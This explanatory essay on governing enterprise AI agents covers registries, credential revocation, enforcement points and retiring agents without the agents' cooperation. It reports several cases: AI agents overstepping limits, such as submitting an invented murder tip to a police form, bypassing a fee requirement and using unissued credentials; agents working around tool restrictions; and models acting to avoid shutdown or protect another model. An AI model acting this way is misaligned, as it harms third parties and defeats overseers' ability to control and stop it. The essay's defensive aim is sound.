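A published contact is useful only if the company can actually stop the agent when someone calls. The promise behind registration, revocation and cleanup is that together they keep any agent from operating outside the organization's control. It rests on five premises:

1. The registry includes every agent.
2. Every route to something valuable passes an enforcement point.
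3. Revocation reaches every credential in time.
4. The agent can't obtain new credentials.
5. Without credentials, it can do little harm.

If each of the five premises held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold at once about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). That estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because strict enforcement can make up for incomplete enrollment. If every company system refuses unknown callers, an unregistered agent can't use any of them. But no other control makes up for the harm an agent can do without credentials.

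### Where the premises hold and where they fail

Enrollment is most nearly complete when agents need something only the company can issue, such as an account in the finance system. It misses agents that already have what they need, most often because they run under an employee's login.

Enforcement points fail in two ways. Some traffic never reaches them, as when a program bypasses the gateway. Sometimes the check itself is too narrow, as when the finance system confirms that the invoice agent is allowed to approve invoices but doesn't check that the invoice matches an order.

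Revocation can't start until somebody notices a problem. In cybersecurity tests that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its Claude models got into the systems of real organizations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organizations in the first three cases had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

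Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company looked for cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a task. The search missed some transcripts, and a fourth case, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four cases and no others as serious, or about one in 120 million transcripts. For about seven months after the January case, nobody knew there was anything to revoke, and Anthropic could find the case only because it had kept the records.

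In that case the model also found and used credentials that nobody had issued to it, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. The agent's registry entry would not have listed them, so an administrator relying on it would have left them active. Canceling abandoned keys, whichever program they belonged to, leaves fewer for a rogue agent to find.

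Most agents stop when the company cancels the API key they use to call their model. But an agent that can get a model from another source can still use web services that are open to the public, including the many websites that accept form submissions from anyone.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described four kinds of behavior. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used URL shorteners to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

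On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a test in which it had to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police website, it filled in a form for tips about an unsolved murder. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the tip described seeing someone matching the suspect's description, although the page described no suspect. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

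It is debatable whether the model broke a rule, because its instructions barred steps such as logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the company might revise that view. In another test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An instruction to a model is therefore a weak substitute for an enforcement point.

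Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. A leftover token that worked for an hour would have added less than 0.1% to that delay. Anthropic notified the police on October 7. They had not known about the tip until then, and they found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

Anthropic described the impact of all the cases it identified as minimal. The police agreed that safeguards had limited the harm but objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from a witness. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) quotes them calling the two-month delay "unacceptable". The safeguard that worked was the police website's spam filter, which Anthropic did not control.

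There was no credential to revoke, because the form was open to anyone. Anthropic stopped the test process and cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, extending a narrower cutoff it had already made. It also said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. On the day of the report, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

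Anthropic knew which model this agent was, what its task was and who had set it, so a registry entry could have been complete and accurate. The entry would have helped the company trace the tip once somebody noticed it, but it would not have stopped the model from sending the form.

In the other cases, an enforcement point worked as designed and still let the agent through. A local government's property map sends working access tokens to every visitor's browser. Claude Mythos 5 took those tokens from the map's settings file and queried the server directly. The server accepted the valid tokens and returned public data that normally costs money. In the cases with web addresses, Anthropic had limited the length of addresses that some of its tools would fetch, partly to block injection attacks, but a short address can lead to a long one.

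Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. Controls that rely on an agent stopping at an error work poorly against this. An agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle will try other routes, so a gap in one enforcement point matters more than it would for a payroll script, which fails when it gets an error.

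Checking the agent's action would have been more useful than checking its identity. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier that watches for models trying to probe or escape a test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it flags something, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The Philadelphia tip came before that announcement, and the classifier might not have flagged it anyway, since the test used real webpages by design. A browsing tool that could read pages but not send forms would probably have stopped the tip, whatever the model was trying to do.

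### OWASP's entry on rogue agents

Rogue agents are the tenth entry in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for agentic applications, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduced in December 2025. According to *OWASP ASI10*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, the entry covers how an agent behaves after it diverges from its intended conduct. Other entries, such as the one on attackers changing an agent's goal, cover the initial break-in.

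This distinction matters when, for example, a malicious email plants an instruction in the invoice agent's memory. Blocking the sender deals with the attack, but the agent may keep following the instruction for weeks. Aikido, another security vendor, lists a similar example from the entry, in which an agent keeps leaking data after a single planted instruction. Its other examples are an approval agent that silently approves unsafe actions and a cost-cutting agent that deletes backups.

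Aikido's summary lists strict governance, sandboxing, behavior monitoring, and kill switches as ways to prevent rogue agents. A registry is part of governance, but a kill switch also relies on it to identify the agent's credentials and running copies.

Monitoring is on the list because a rogue agent's actions can each look reasonable. Snyk's training course *Rogue agents* warns that rule-based controls that check one action at a time can miss such an agent. Suppose the finance system requires a second approval for any invoice over $1,000. If the invoice agent approves 40 invoices of $950 from one supplier in a day, it pays out $38,000 without triggering the rule. A program that adds up approvals by supplier would catch this, if somebody had built it and set a sensible daily limit.

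The Philadelphia tip does not fit the OWASP entry well, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model concealed anything, but Anthropic still stopped the test.

### Four agents, four different controls

The controls work very differently depending on why an agent is out of bounds.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners compare a hijacked agent to an insider threat, since it can use its legitimate access to steal data while appearing to work normally. Its log entries look legitimate because they carry a trusted identity. In one of their scenarios, an attacker compromises another company's scheduling component inside an agent that sorts customer support requests. The attacker uses the agent's broad access to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

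Narrow permissions would help most in that scenario, because they limit how much the attacker gets before anyone notices. A support agent, for example, doesn't need access to the refunds agent. Once someone notices, an investigator can compare what the agent has been doing with the purpose recorded in its registry entry, and an administrator can use the entry's list of credentials to see what to cancel.

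An agent's own reasoning can misdirect it, as happened with the Philadelphia tip. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on another case, in which a customer's AI assistant reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking system was supposed to allow and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant achieved what its user had asked for in a way the user had not explicitly approved, and it couldn't undo the removal.

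Revocation comes too late if an agent like this does harm with its first wrong action. The directorate recommends that a person review agents' actions, particularly where they may affect other people or outside services. Reviewing every action would take a lot of staff time, so it makes sense to reserve review for actions the agent can't reverse. If the gym's booking system had enforced its own time limit, it would have refused the reservation whether a person or an agent requested it.

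Registries work best on forgotten agents. The invoice agent with no remaining work doesn't hide, look for new keys or resist an expiry date. Someone once enrolled it, so a review can find it, and an automatic expiry can end its access even if no one acts. Most of the evidence for registries, such as the surveys on retirement and the old credentials at Cloudflare, concerns this kind of neglect, so it is much weaker evidence of how registries perform against agents that actively work around controls.

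At the other extreme, a hostile operator has no reason to enroll an agent. If the operator is an employee, the company's systems can still refuse the agent, and device scans may find it. If the operator is an outsider whom nobody can identify, the company's registry has no entry for the agent and can help only indirectly. Internal systems refuse unregistered callers, so the outsider first needs to steal a credential, and activity that matches no entry looks more suspicious.

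The company that provides the model is better placed to notice a rogue agent. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic identified a Chinese operation using its models after classifiers picked up suspicious activity, which investigators then examined with Claude's help. They looked at many prompts together, because a single request to scan for vulnerabilities might come from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic does not rely on the model to refuse, since it assumes that people can trick any model. A provider can close a hostile operator's account, but it cannot cut off someone who runs a downloadable model on their own machines, which leaves only the targets' own defenses.

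| Agent | What the registry contributes | What does the most |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | Its purpose and a list of credentials to cancel | Narrow permissions, then fast revocation |
| Misdirected by its own reasoning | A way to trace the action afterward | Limits on actions, and a person's approval for irreversible ones |
| Forgotten | The means of finding it and someone to ask | Expiry dates and regular review |
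| Run by someone hostile | Almost nothing, except that unknown callers stand out | Monitoring by the model provider and the target's own defenses |

A registry is less useful the less willing operators are to register their agents, and it is nearly useless when nobody intended to register. A company should therefore not count its registry as protection against attackers. For that, it should spend money on narrow permissions and on systems that check each request.

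### Retiring an agent without its help

Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces, and some acted to avoid being shut down or replaced, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those original tests and described other ways models can go against a user's instructions.

A company can plan for a rogue agent without first deciding how likely one is, because other problems call for the same precaution. A crashed agent can't help with its own retirement, a hijacked one may follow the attacker's instructions, and a faulty one may mistakenly report that it has finished. No step in a retirement should therefore depend on the agent's cooperation.

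Several ordinary procedures do depend on it. The standard request for canceling an OAuth token comes from the program that holds the token, and under Drake's draft for a global registry, only a holder of the agent's keys can decommission it. Each such step needs a counterpart that someone else can carry out:

| Step | Version that depends on the agent | Version that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| End its access | The agent returns its tokens | An administrator disables the identity and cancels each key with its issuer |
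| Finish its work | The agent reports that it is idle | A clerk compares invoices received with invoices processed |
| Stop it | The agent runs its own shutdown routine | The platform stops every copy and disables the configuration |
| Confirm the result | The agent reports that it has no access left | A tester tries each old credential |
| Keep its records | The agent exports its log | Other systems have already logged its actions where it can't edit them |

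The left-hand versions are still worth using with a healthy agent, because it may report a half-finished invoice that would take the clerk an hour to find. But the company shouldn't accept the agent's answer as proof.

An agent also must not be able to prevent its own retirement, even by accident. Its permissions should not let it edit its registry entry, change its expiry date, issue credentials or delete its logs. Indirect routes are easier to miss. For example, the company might ask the invoice agent's sponsor every quarter to confirm that the agent is still needed, and send the request to the shared mailbox where invoices arrive. The agent can read that mailbox, and if it follows the confirmation link while processing messages, it renews its own access. The request should go to an inbox the agent can't reach, and the confirmation should require the sponsor's own login.

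The same caution applies when a company uses one agent to retire another, which is tempting when there are thousands to retire. Anthropic's list of motives that models have pursued against a user's instructions includes protecting another model. An agent can reasonably draft the plan, find the keys and fill in the forms. For the final check, a simple script that tries each old credential and records whether it is refused costs less than an agent and doesn't rely on a model's judgment.
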